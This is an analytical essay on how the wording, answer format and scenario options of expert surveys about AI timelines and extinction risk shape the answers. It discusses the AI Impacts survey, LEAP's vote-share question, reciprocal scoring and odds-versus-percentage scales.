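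The dispute matters in practice when two people compare their sheets. Suppose they have the same evidence, but one is at 2% and the other at 20%. If uniqueness is true, at least one of them has misjudged the evidence, and each should probably change their estimate unless they have some reason to think the other person made the mistake. If permissivism is true, both may have judged the evidence well, and learning that they disagree gives them less reason to change their estimates.

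The Snapshot can't show which view respondents hold, because it doesn't hold the evidence constant. Informed people have read different papers and talked to different researchers. A believer in uniqueness could mark a wide range because they think each set of evidence supports one number but the sets differ. They might also count an honest mistake as reasonable. The optimist's answer that 10% is "wrong" but reasonable makes sense if the optimist believes in uniqueness. A permissivist might have said that 10% was fine for someone else. To separate the two views, the form would need a question about which probabilities a careful person could hold *with exactly the respondent's evidence*.

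### Reporting the range next to the probability

Intelligence analysts have a similar problem. American agencies attach "low", "moderate" or "high" confidence to their judgments as well as saying how likely something is, but it's often unclear what the confidence refers to. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser propose replacing it with three separate things:

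- how reliable the available evidence is,
- how widely reasonable people could disagree about the probability,
- how much the probability is likely to change as new information comes in.

The Snapshot's reasonable range covers the probabilities that others could reasonably hold. A decision maker needs to know this separately from what others will say, though the two are easy to confuse.

Suppose an adviser gives a disaster a 20% probability and says that reasonable opinions run from 5% to 50%. If a test next year will settle the matter, the adviser might have a one-in-three chance of moving to 50% and a two-in-three chance of moving to 5%, which averages to the present 20%. It could then make sense to wait for the test before doing anything expensive. If people will instead still be arguing about the same evidence in ten years, the range is just as wide, but there is nothing to gain by waiting.

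Friedman and Zeckhauser tested the proposal in two survey experiments. In the first, national security professionals evaluated high-stakes decisions, and each of the three descriptions affected their evaluations differently. In the second, people with little experience of assessing uncertainty made political forecasts and could consistently tell the three apart. This is encouraging for the Snapshot because it suggests that ordinary respondents can understand a question about reasonable opinion without confusing it with one about the evidence. But the experiments didn't test how good people's ranges are, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

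### Who is "reasonable and informed"?

The obvious objection to these ranges is that nobody has defined "reasonable and informed". One Snapshot respondent complained that a lot depended on the phrase, and thought that fewer than 1,000 people in the world, and possibly fewer than 100, met the description they had used. Another respondent might include anyone who has read a couple of books on the subject, and would probably mark a wider range even if the two agreed about everything else.

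Judging what others could reasonably think can also be circular. If someone decides who is reasonable partly by their probabilities, the range of reasonable estimates will always be close to that person's own view. Kokotajlo and the optimist would probably each call the other's view unreasonable, which doesn't help an outsider decide which of them has the better idea of what is reasonable.

One way to check a range is to compare it with what informed people actually answer. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the mean answer for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within a hundred years was 14.4%, so some people must have answered above 10%. This doesn't contradict the optimist, because the survey's event and deadline differ from the Snapshot's. But someone who kept the 10% limit for the survey's question would have to say that some of the researchers publishing at the leading AI conferences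 are uninformed or unreasonable. If they were willing to say so, readers would at least know how strictly they defined "informed" and "reasonable".

A form could also name the group. For example:

> Think of researchers who have published at a leading AI conference in the past two years. Give the range you expect to contain the middle 80% of their answers to this statement.

Someone could later check a prediction of what others will say against a survey, and respondents wouldn't have to agree on what "reasonable" means. But the prediction doesn't show whether the respondent thinks others have good reason for their answers. A respondent might expect nearly all AI researchers to answer below 1% and also think that they're being careless.

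### LEAP's vote-share question

LEAP's organizers asked for a prediction of this kind in their first wave, in the summer of 2025. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. They then answered a vote-share question, forecasting "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each description, at that date, as the best match for what had happened. The experts' answers for rapid progress averaged 23%, and the middle half ranged from 10% to 30%.

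In the first version of their report, released on 10 November 2025, Murphy and colleagues described what the panelists had forecast in three ways, none of them accurate. They wrote that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the world most closely matching the rapid scenario. In a footnote, they said they had asked for the *probability* that panelists would choose each scenario. Elsewhere, they described the task as forecasting whether the average panelist would say that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid.

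Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed this, and one of them compared the question to an election. A forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote could easily give that candidate an 80% or 90% chance of winning. Similarly, a panelist who expects 30% of the panel to choose "slow" should answer 30%, however confident they are in that estimate.

By early December the institute had corrected the report. *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement on the forum, now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. An automatically generated summary underneath still says that experts "assign only a 23% chance" to very rapid progress.

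The mistake is easy to miss because the three probabilities and the three vote shares each have to add up to 100%. Some panelists apparently confused the two as well. One superforecaster admitted answering with their own probability, and the three-and-a-half pages of scenario descriptions ended without a reminder of what to forecast. The average of 23% may therefore mix people's own probabilities with their predictions of the vote.

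### How far the vote can be from the belief

A comment under *Introducing LEAP* credits the forum user titotal with an important part in getting the correction made. titotal gave an example of how different the answers can be. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If progress is rapid, the expert thinks there's a 90% chance that the panel will say so. If it isn't, there's still a 20% chance that the panel will say "rapid" by mistake. The probability that the panel says "rapid" is then

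$$0.23 \times 0.9 + 0.77 \times 0.2 = 0.361,$$

or about 36%. If the panel were instead wrong 10% of the time in either direction, the answer would be about 28%. Ordinary mistakes therefore account for about 5 of the 13 points between 23% and 36%, and the panel's lean towards "rapid" accounts for the other 8.

But the panelists had to forecast a share of votes, so 90% and 20% are now vote shares. The expert thinks there's a 23% chance that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that only 20% will. The expert's best answer depends on how the organizers score the forecasts. The table gives the expected penalty for three possible answers, in percentage points.

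| Answer | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,127 | 16.1 |
| 23% | 1,039 | 17.7 |
| 36.1% | 868 | 24.8 |

With squared-error scoring, the best answer is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, which is again 36.1%. With absolute-error scoring, the best answer is 20%, because raising it by one point would bring it closer to the truth with a probability of 23% and further away with a probability of 77%. The institute uses squared error, so this expert should answer 36%, even though they're sure that the vote won't be near 36%. Their own credence of 23% isn't the best answer under either rule.

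The next table applies the same formula in reverse. It shows what average belief in rapid progress would produce an average answer of 23% if all of the experts had the same expectations about the panel and gave the best answer under squared-error scoring.

| Votes for "rapid" if progress is rapid | Votes for "rapid" if it isn't | Implied average belief |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
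| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 10% | 26% |
| 50% | 5% | 40% |

These expectations all seem possible for a panel that has to judge uneven progress across many fields. The published average could therefore reflect beliefs from about 4% to 40%, even if everyone read the question correctly.

### Why the institute asked about votes

The institute asked about the panel partly because Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, wanted forecasts that researchers could score. In 2030 people may well disagree about whether progress was moderate or rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes. Karger also gave the example of Bob, a stubborn panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Bob's answer can still be useful if he has to predict what his peers will say and is rewarded for accuracy.

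titotal accepted that scoring was valuable, but doubted that one question could separate Bob's view from the panel's. Suppose two people both answer 50%. One thinks that rapid progress is 50% likely and that the panel will be nearly unanimous either way. The other has a completely different view of AI progress, but thinks the panelists will choose more or less at random. Their answers are identical.

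Karger also thought the error had little effect on the report, which had five main findings with several pieces of evidence for each. That seems right, since this was one question out of 18. But it was one of the few about AI progress as a whole, and the authors used it to compare their experts with the heads of AI companies. Those executives were talking about what would happen, so the comparison needs the experts' own probabilities.

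### Scoring people by their predictions of others

Three years earlier, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had made a much fuller case for this kind of question in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They start from the problem that nobody can score a forecast about 2100 until 2100, and nobody can ever score some judgments, such as whether an explanation is insightful. They propose "reciprocal scoring", in which the organizers randomly divide very accurate forecasters into teams and each team predicts another team's median answer. The forecasters can find out within days how well they did.

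The hope is that the best way to predict what other careful people will say is to think carefully about the question oneself. But if everybody agrees in advance to answer 50%, they can all predict each other perfectly without thinking about AI at all. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, because no one can gain by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues want rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical, so that the only equilibrium left is the one in which people study the question and give their best guesses.

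They call scores based on other people's opinions a "silver standard", against the "gold standard" of what happens, and would trust them only where they demonstrably reduce noise or bias or help to predict real events. Forecasters who do well on one standard also tend to do well on the other, at least for short-range questions. This leaves the most important gap for AI risk, because if all of the accurate short-range forecasters share a blind spot about unprecedented events, they can predict each other extremely well and all be wrong.

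LEAP's question also lacks the main advantage of reciprocal scoring. The panelists predicted a vote at the end of 2030, so they have to wait more than five years for feedback. They also had to guess both what AI will be like by then and how their colleagues will describe it, whereas a team that predicts another team's present forecast only has to guess what the others think now.

### Asking for both

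titotal's remedy is to ask for each thing separately:

- How likely is it that progress will be slow, moderate or rapid?
- How likely is each of these to be the panel's most common answer?
- If progress is rapid, what percentage of the panel will say so?

Nobody can score the first answer objectively, but it's the one most readers want. The organizers can score the second, and the third too if progress is rapid. Together they also show how much a respondent trusts the panel. If three questions are too many for one survey, titotal would drop the second or the third.

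This is close to what Karger and colleagues recommended in 2022 under the name "shadowing". They proposed pairing every question that will take years to settle with a second one about what other forecasters will say. They expected participants to complain that the two questions were nearly the same, but the confusion over LEAP's 23% is fairly good evidence that the difference matters.

Asking people both what they believe and what they expect others to say can help find the truth when most people are wrong. Dražen Prelec and colleagues showed this in 2017 with questions such as whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect most people to get it wrong. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predicted, and Prelec's method picks the answer that is more popular than expected.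 It works because some people know the answer and know that most others don't. With AI risk, a minority may be just as convinced that it sees what others have missed, but be mistaken.

The institute has since asked questions that come closer to ordinary probabilities. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues reused the three scenarios in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and asked respondents for the probability that a panel of experts would judge each one the best match. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario 14.0%, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%.

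This wording has an advantage over asking for the vote share. The expert who expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% otherwise, can answer with their own belief, 23%. If only 20% choose "rapid", it loses, because at least one of the other two scenarios must get 40% or more. So "rapid" wins exactly when progress is rapid. Asked for the vote share, the same expert would have answered 36%.

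The later survey, with its new wording, produced lower numbers than LEAP's 23%, as titotal's example would suggest. The wording may not be the cause, though, because the later survey also had different respondents, more than half of its experts were economists, and it took place some months later.

Even when a question is clearly worded to ask what a panel will say, a headline can present the answers as forecasts of the event itself. In LEAP's wave of April and May 2026, respondents gave the probability that more than half of the panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert answered 80%. Respondents also gave a date for this agreement, assuming it happens, and the median was 2050. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the heading above these results describes 2050 as the median forecast for when AGI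 "will occur".

That drops two details. One is that AGI could exist for years before half of a panel agrees that it does. The other is the assumption behind the date. An 80% chance of agreement, with an even chance by 2050 if it happens at all, comes to only a 40% chance by 2050. The experts' date for a 75% chance, on the same assumption, was 2065, which makes 60% overall. The date with even odds is therefore somewhere around 2057. (This is rough, because the medians come from different people's answers.)

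In May 2024, Dreksler and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when AI systems would have subjective experience, meaning that they perceive and feel things from their own point of view. Respondents also predicted the forecasts of their own group and the other group. Both groups generally predicted earlier dates than people actually gave, but they predicted their own group's answers accurately when respondents had to name the year in which AI subjective experience would reach a given probability.

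The two groups actually agreed closely. Both had a median of 2030 for a 10% chance and 2050 for a 50% chance. At these two levels, people who assumed the other group thought as theirs did would have been right.

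## How the wording of a statement changes the answer

Researchers can measure how much the wording of a statement changes the answers by giving different versions to randomly chosen groups. A single completed sheet can't show this, because nobody knows how the same person would have answered a different version. The AI Impacts survey of October 2023 used this method with 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

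The dates and probabilities from this survey show what researchers believed less than a year after ChatGPT came out, and many of those researchers have surely changed their minds. The differences between the versions are more useful today, because people still write questions in the same ways.

### Who saw which question

To keep the survey short, Grace and colleagues gave most questions to only some of the respondents. 1,714 people gave usable answers about when machines could do every task, and 774 about when machines could do every occupation. For questions about dates, a random half of the respondents received years and gave probabilities, while the other half received probabilities and gave years. Each person kept the same format throughout to avoid confusion. Everyone answered a general question about the long-run effects of AI and also received one of three questions about extinction.

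Random groups of this size should have nearly the same beliefs on average. If their average answers differ by much more than chance would produce, the cause must be something about the questions. But the difference doesn't show which version produces more accurate answers.

### All tasks and all occupations

The survey defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as achieved once machines without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than people. "Full automation of labor" means that for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude jobs where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Both also include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so it doesn't matter whether anyone uses the machines.

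An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The forecast date for full automation of labor, which is about occupations, should therefore be no later than the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is about tasks. But the respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labor by 2116, 69 years later. The gap was 77 years in the 2016 survey and 104 years in the 2022 survey.

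Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves to get these dates. The gap also appears in the raw answers, which Adamczewski (2024) published in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, so it isn't just a product of the curve fitting. The table gives the medians.

| Question | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| **Respondents who named a year** | | |
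| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| **Respondents who gave a probability** | | |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

(The longest period is different for tasks and occupations because of a mistake in the 2016 survey, which Grace and colleagues kept so that they could compare the years.)

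Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what causes the gap, and they suggest several explanations. One is that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Someone who expects a world war might therefore give a later date for occupations. But the disruption would have to be very likely. In Adamczewski's recalculation, the chance for occupations reaches 20% in 2051, when the chance for tasks is already above 50%. If disruption were the whole explanation, it would have to prevent or delay full automation in at least

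$$1 - \frac{0.20}{0.50} = 60\%$$

of the cases in which it would otherwise have been possible by 2051. Some researchers may be that gloomy, but it's hard to believe that the average one is.

The preprint of the same paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), adds that people may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Other answers in the survey count against this explanation. Respondents expected "AI researcher", a job done mostly at a computer, to become fully automatable later than "surgeon", and both later than every task. When they were asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they also chose computer and mathematical jobs most often (91 answers), ahead of science (77) and healthcare (56).

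A better explanation is that people give later dates after thinking about hard cases. Before they dated full automation, respondents had to date four particular occupations and name one that would be among the last. Respondents asked about tasks had no such list. The survey's narrower questions fit this explanation. The combined forecast for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics was 27 years, compared with 24 years for *every* task. Mathematicians sometimes solve such problems, so this is one of the tasks, yet it got a later date than all of them together. Nobody seems to have tested the explanation directly. Researchers could do so by having half of the tasks group first name the task that machines will master last, and then give a date for all tasks.

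Some people may also have understood "full automation of labor" as a world in which machines have actually replaced the workers, despite the instruction about feasibility. Adamczewski found that the probabilities for full automation by 2080 and by 2100 fall into two big clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. The answers about tasks don't split like this. Two clusters are what one would expect if half of the respondents were thinking about what machines can do and the other half about what employers and governments will allow. (They could also come from a very deep disagreement about one and the same question.)

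Grace and colleagues estimated the date a third way, by asking researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it, then extending that rate of progress in a straight line. The median was 19 years, close to the 24 years for tasks and far from the 93 years for occupations. But most researchers' own areas are much narrower than "every task", so this is weak evidence that the 24-year estimate reflects what they really believed.

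Wording also matters outside the survey. Adamczewski found that people had reported the date for tasks far more widely than the date for occupations. He suggests combining the two sets of answers, which gives a 50% chance by 2073. That makes sense if both groups were trying to answer the same question, but not if many people in the occupations group were forecasting when jobs will disappear, because the combined date would then mix forecasts of different events.

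Asking about feasibility also makes forecasts harder to check. For its narrower tasks, the AI Impacts survey counts something as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year. When Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), they used "achieved and made public" instead. In one of their examples, researchers in 2016 had given a 50% chance that by about 2020 it would be feasible for AI to beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds. No system had done it by 2022, but because the forecast was about feasibility, nobody could say whether it had been wrong. Perhaps no large company had tried, since most winners of the annual competition came from universities, or perhaps the game was still too hard, as the organizers suspected.

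### Three questions about extinction

All three extinction questions are about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the stated cause and in whether they have a deadline.

| What causes the outcome | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
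| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

If humanity dies out because it can't control advanced AI, then AI advances have caused its extinction. AI advances could also cause extinction in other ways, for instance if terrorists use AI to design a virus. The probability of extinction from loss of control therefore can't be higher than the probability of extinction from AI advances. Yet the mean answer for loss of control was 3.2 percentage points higher. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce such a large difference less than once in a hundred times. The mean for loss of control was also higher in 2022, at 20.5% compared with 15.7%, though the groups were much smaller. Each person saw only one of the questions, so no individual contradicted themselves.

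Psychologists have long known that adding detail to a statement can make it seem more probable. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment in which some professional forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though relations could also end without an invasion. A specific story is easier to imagine, and a statement about losing control of AI may raise estimates in the same way because it already contains an explanation of how things go wrong.

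Someone could also read the sentence as saying that humans *will* be unable to control advanced AI, and then estimate how likely this is to cause extinction. This conditional probability can easily be higher than the overall risk. The survey can't show how many people read it this way.

The medians make the effect of the wording look bigger than it was. The median was 10% when the wording mentioned control and 5% when it didn't, but the share of people who answered at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%. Most people give round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of people answer at least 10%. Saying that researchers think the risk is twice as high if you mention control would match the medians but be quite misleading.

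The 100-year deadline made less difference. The mean was 1.8 points lower with it, which could well be chance, and the median was the same. The researchers may have thought that nearly all of the danger would come within a century, which would fit their estimate of 2047 for HLMI, or many of them may have paid little attention to the deadline. A version with a ten-year deadline would help distinguish these explanations, because anyone who read it carefully should give a much lower probability.

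The general question came out lower than any of these. It told everybody to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and to divide 100% between five kinds of long-run effect, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, with a median of 5%. One would expect a higher number than for extinction or severe disempowerment, because "extremely bad" sounds broader and the question assumes that somebody builds the AI. (The extinction questions do include risks from AI weaker than HLMI, which might explain a little of the difference.)

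The same people gave 9% here and between 14% and 19% when asked about extinction directly, so differences between groups can't explain the gap. Having to assign probabilities to good outcomes as well may have reminded them how many ways things can go right. Grace and colleagues call the answers mostly consistent, which is fair for the medians, but the highest of the four means is more than twice the lowest.

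### Giving a probability or naming a year

Timeline questions commonly take one of two forms. In a fixed-year question, the respondent gives a probability for a set year, as in "How likely is HLMI by 2043?" In a fixed-probability question, the respondent names the year for a set probability, as in "By what year is HLMI 50% likely?" Someone who thinks HLMI is 30% likely by 2043 and 50% likely by 2057 should answer "30%" to the first question and "2057" to the second. Both answers describe the same belief, so the format shouldn't matter.

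Forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) depended heavily on whether people were asked for years or probabilities. The combined forecast of the 875 people who named years reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040, while that of the 837 people who gave probabilities took 34 years, until 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two sets of answers.

The raw answers show the same thing. When respondents had to name the year in which HLMI would be 50% likely, the median answer was 20 years away, but when they had to give a probability for 20 years, the median was 30%. The effect also appeared with a nearer and more specific milestone, the automation of retail sales jobs. When Grace and colleagues asked how likely this was by 2043, the median answer was 50%. Among the people who had to name the year with a 50% chance, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier, according to Adamczewski.

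Zhang and colleagues had found the effect in their own survey in 2019. They analysed the forecasts of 289 researchers and reported that fixed-probability questions led to "57% shorter" timelines. This seems to be a slip. The estimated effect was −0.570 on the *logarithm* of the number of years, and

$$e^{-0.570} \approx 0.57,$$

so the timelines were about 57% *as long*, or 43% shorter. The estimate is also uncertain, and anything from 17% to 61% shorter would be compatible with the data. Zhang and colleagues ask people who cite the result to add that it doesn't survive a correction for multiple comparisons. They tested many possible influences at once, such as gender, region and number of citations, and some of these will look important by luck. But the surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 all found an effect in the same direction, so it's very unlikely to be luck here.

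Nobody knows why fixed-year and fixed-probability questions get different answers. The years in a fixed-year question may work as hints, so that people who see "10 years, 20 years, 40 years" assume these are sensible dates. Or a fixed-probability question may suggest that the event is certain to happen eventually. A sceptic can answer a fixed-year question by entering 0% three times, but has to answer a fixed-probability question by writing "never" in a box meant for a number. Some people did this, and Grace and colleagues counted it as 100 million years.

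Fixed-year questions lead to a different mistake. The probability of something happening within 20 years can't be lower than the probability of it happening within 10, but some people seem to have treated the three boxes as shares that have to add up to 100%. Grace and colleagues removed 117 answers from 67 people for this reason, and another 555 answers in which the probabilities went down over time. These were a small share of the nearly 18,000 answers they had to check. A web form could catch such mistakes as people fill it in.

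It's also unclear which format gives better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues weight both equally. That is reasonable for a survey average, but it doesn't help someone compare two people. The AI Views Snapshot uses fixed years, 2035 and 2100, whereas Scott Alexander gave the years by which AGI is 25%, 50% and 75% likely. Someone who fills in the Snapshot may therefore seem to expect slower progress than Alexander, even if the two would have agreed on a shared form. A list could ask for both the probability by 2035 and the year by which the probability reaches 50%. If someone answers 30% by 2035 and 50% by 2033, the form could flag the contradiction and let them decide which one they meant.

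### Which scenarios to offer

Organizers can also influence the answers through the options they provide. LEAP's panelists had to forecast how many of their colleagues would choose a slow, moderate or rapid scenario as the best match for AI progress by the end of 2030. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that even the slow scenario assumed large advances, and that there was no slower option.

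In the slow scenario, AI can do roughly half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours. It can also write a three-minute song that listeners consider as good as one from a major record label, and book a week's family holiday after a few instructions. Some homes have robots that make coffee and load the dishwasher, though more slowly than most people. In a comment under titotal's post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a critic called this scenario "way too aggressive as a baseline". The critic considered it close to AGI, and noted that Metaculus forecasters didn't expect such household robots until mid-2032.

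One of the LEAP report's authors replied that panelists only had to choose the *best* match. Somebody who expects no progress can still pick "slow", because it's closer to their view than the other two scenarios. The instructions also said that reasonable people might disagree about what counts as slow, and that some abilities might advance faster than others. The author added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. The team had tried a version that described what AI could do at the time, but longer surveys tire people and make their answers worse. The author agreed that the report should mention the "best match" wording when presenting the results.

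The reply shows that everybody had an option to choose, but readers still can't tell what the experts meant by "slow". On average, the experts expected 28% of the panel to choose it. Some of them may have been thinking of a world with coffee-making robots and hit songs by AI, and others of a world in which progress stopped in 2025. A government would want to prepare very differently for these two worlds.

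The label may also have changed the answers. If an institute that studies AI forecasts describes a future as "slow", a panelist with no firm opinion may conclude that most informed people expect faster progress. This would be easy to test by giving half of the panel a fourth scenario in which AI in 2030 is about as capable as it was in 2025. If only the forecasts for "slow" fell, the original list did little harm. If the forecasts for "moderate" and "rapid" also fell, the original list had led people to predict faster progress.

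For software, at least, the slow scenario turned out to be less ambitious than the critic thought. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the evaluation group METR found in May 2026 that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. Such a model can probably complete half of the tasks that are much longer. METR's tasks aren't freelance jobs and don't involve robots, but the eight-hour threshold for software no longer looked like a bold forecast for 2030.

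### What a conditional date hides

A date that reads as a plain forecast may depend on an assumption. LEAP's median year for AGI was 2050, assuming that most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts put the chance of such agreement at 80%. Accounting for that chance moves the year with even odds to about 2057, if the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065.

The difference would be much larger for a sceptic. Suppose someone gives only a 60% chance that the panel will agree before 2100, but gives the same dates as the median expert if it does, including a 75% chance by 2065. Their overall probability of agreement by 2065 is 0.60 × 0.75 = 45%, so they reach 50% some time after that. Someone who gives the same dates but only a 45% chance of agreement before 2100 doesn't reach 50% this century. Both would still answer "2050" to LEAP's question about the date, like the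 median expert.

Multiplying LEAP's medians gives only an illustrative figure, because the person who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other. The following table shows how far off the result can be for an invented panel of three people.

| Person | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 30% | 27% |
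| Ben | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Carla | 40% | 50% | 20% |

The medians of the first two columns are 80% and 50%, and multiplying them gives 40%. But the median of the three panelists' overall probabilities is 27%. The institute could avoid this discrepancy by calculating each panelist's overall probability before taking the median.

The definition of AGI matters too. LEAP defines it as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals, by the standards of 2025, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks and cost at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. A footnote in the institute's announcement doesn't mention cost, and defines AGI as a commercial system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That level of performance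 sounds considerably harder to reach, since the best person in an occupation can be far better than someone at the 90th percentile.

The closeness of LEAP's 2050 to the AI Impacts survey's 2047 for HLMI is mostly a coincidence. HLMI is more demanding in some respects, because it includes physical work and must cost less than human workers, but it only has to be feasible, whereas LEAP's milestone requires a product on the market and agreement from a panel. The two groups also answered two and a half years apart.

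The date for HLMI is conditional as well, because respondents had to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. If a person gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 on this assumption, but sees a 25% chance that a war will stop AI research well before then, their overall probability is 37.5%. It's unclear whether an international ban on AI research would count as a "negative disruption", and a respondent who thinks a ban would be good might say no.

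Zhang and colleagues point out that the type of curve they fitted to the answers, which Grace and colleagues also used, always rises to 100% eventually. It therefore can't represent the views of respondents who may believe there's a real chance HLMI will never exist. Asking directly for the probability that it never exists would solve this and add only one line to the form.

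## How the answer scale changes the answer

A change of answer format once changed people's answers much more than any of the wordings in the AI Impacts survey did. Alongside the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability that humanity would be extinct by 2100. They answered in percentages, and the median was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures lay between those of the tournament's superforecasters and its experts, so neither looked odd.

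The institute then went back to people from the same sample with a new form. It gave them ten examples of events with known probabilities, among them a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction was now 1 in 15 million, which is lower by a factor of

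$$0.05 \times 15{,}000{,}000 = 750{,}000.$$

When the answer scale changed, the estimate for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, from 2% to 1 in 30 million. In a world of eight billion people, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and a 1-in-15-million chance to about 530.

It's hard to say that these people believed either number. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. His example was Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. Asked on a New York Times podcast for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, she said she had to be an optimist and put it at about 15%. Many of the graduates probably meant something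 like "unlikely, but I can't rule it out" and chose a number from the part of the scale that the form made them think of.

### The odds or the examples?

The new form changed both the scale and the list of rare events. Readers of the institute's announcement, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, disagreed about which change mattered more. One expected odds to lower the answers even with hardly any examples, because people see odds in lotteries and percentages in elections. Another suspected that the examples had more effect and proposed a test with two groups. One group would see the rare events as percentages, with death by lightning at 0.0003%, and answer in percentages. The other would see only everyday examples, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6), and answer in odds. If the examples have more effect than the scale, the first group should give the tiny numbers.

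The institute has tried something close to half of this. It removed the rarest events from the list, and several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. Their answers partly reflect the institute's choice of examples, and show that they consider the risk very small, but not how small. Asking the same people twice is also a problem, because someone who has just said 5% may well decide that was too high after seeing the same question with a list of freak accidents.

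The scale has an effect of its own, though. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, 409 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law judged how likely a patient was to harm someone after discharge. Clinicians whose scale had more room for small probabilities gave lower estimates. Those who answered in frequencies (a number of patients out of a given total) also gave lower estimates on average than those who answered in probabilities. But among clinicians who gave the same estimate, those who used frequencies considered the patient a higher risk. One of the institute's readers had the same intuition about AI, that "0.1%" sounds low and "1 in a thousand" sounds high. So if estimates drop when a survey switches to odds, part of the drop may come from people expressing the same worry with a smaller number.

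None of this shows that the lower answers are worse. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her that the chance for lightning is 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000, so the example raised her estimate and made it much more accurate. But Rodriguez could reason that stings probably kill more people than lightning does, and it's much less clear how to compare lightning with human extinction.

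### Would experts move as much?

A member of the institute's staff, commenting in a personal capacity, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that it probably mattered less for the tournament itself, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic agreed that the effect would be smaller there, but pointed out that even an effect much smaller than a factor of several hundred thousand could change the results. If odds and examples lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by 10,000, their medians for extinction through AI would fall from 0.38% and 3% to roughly 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000. The risk would then look negligible, and the well-known gap between the two groups would almost disappear.

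Karger said that as of September 2024 the institute hadn't run the experiment on either group. The closest evidence is from other professions. The clinicians were judging the kind of risk they deal with at work, but the scale still affected their answers, and instruction in how to make such judgments didn't remove the effect. An earlier study, *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, also found the effect in forensic clinicians, and suggests that people don't hold such probabilities in a consistent, quantitative form.

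A clinician who reads about a new patient has to come up with a number on the spot, whereas an AI researcher who has been saying "10%" for years can just convert it to "1 in 10". A settled view therefore probably makes people's answers less likely to change with the answer scale. But that consistency doesn't show that the number was right to begin with. Nearly everyone in this debate talks in percentages, and the researcher most likely settled on 10% while thinking in them.

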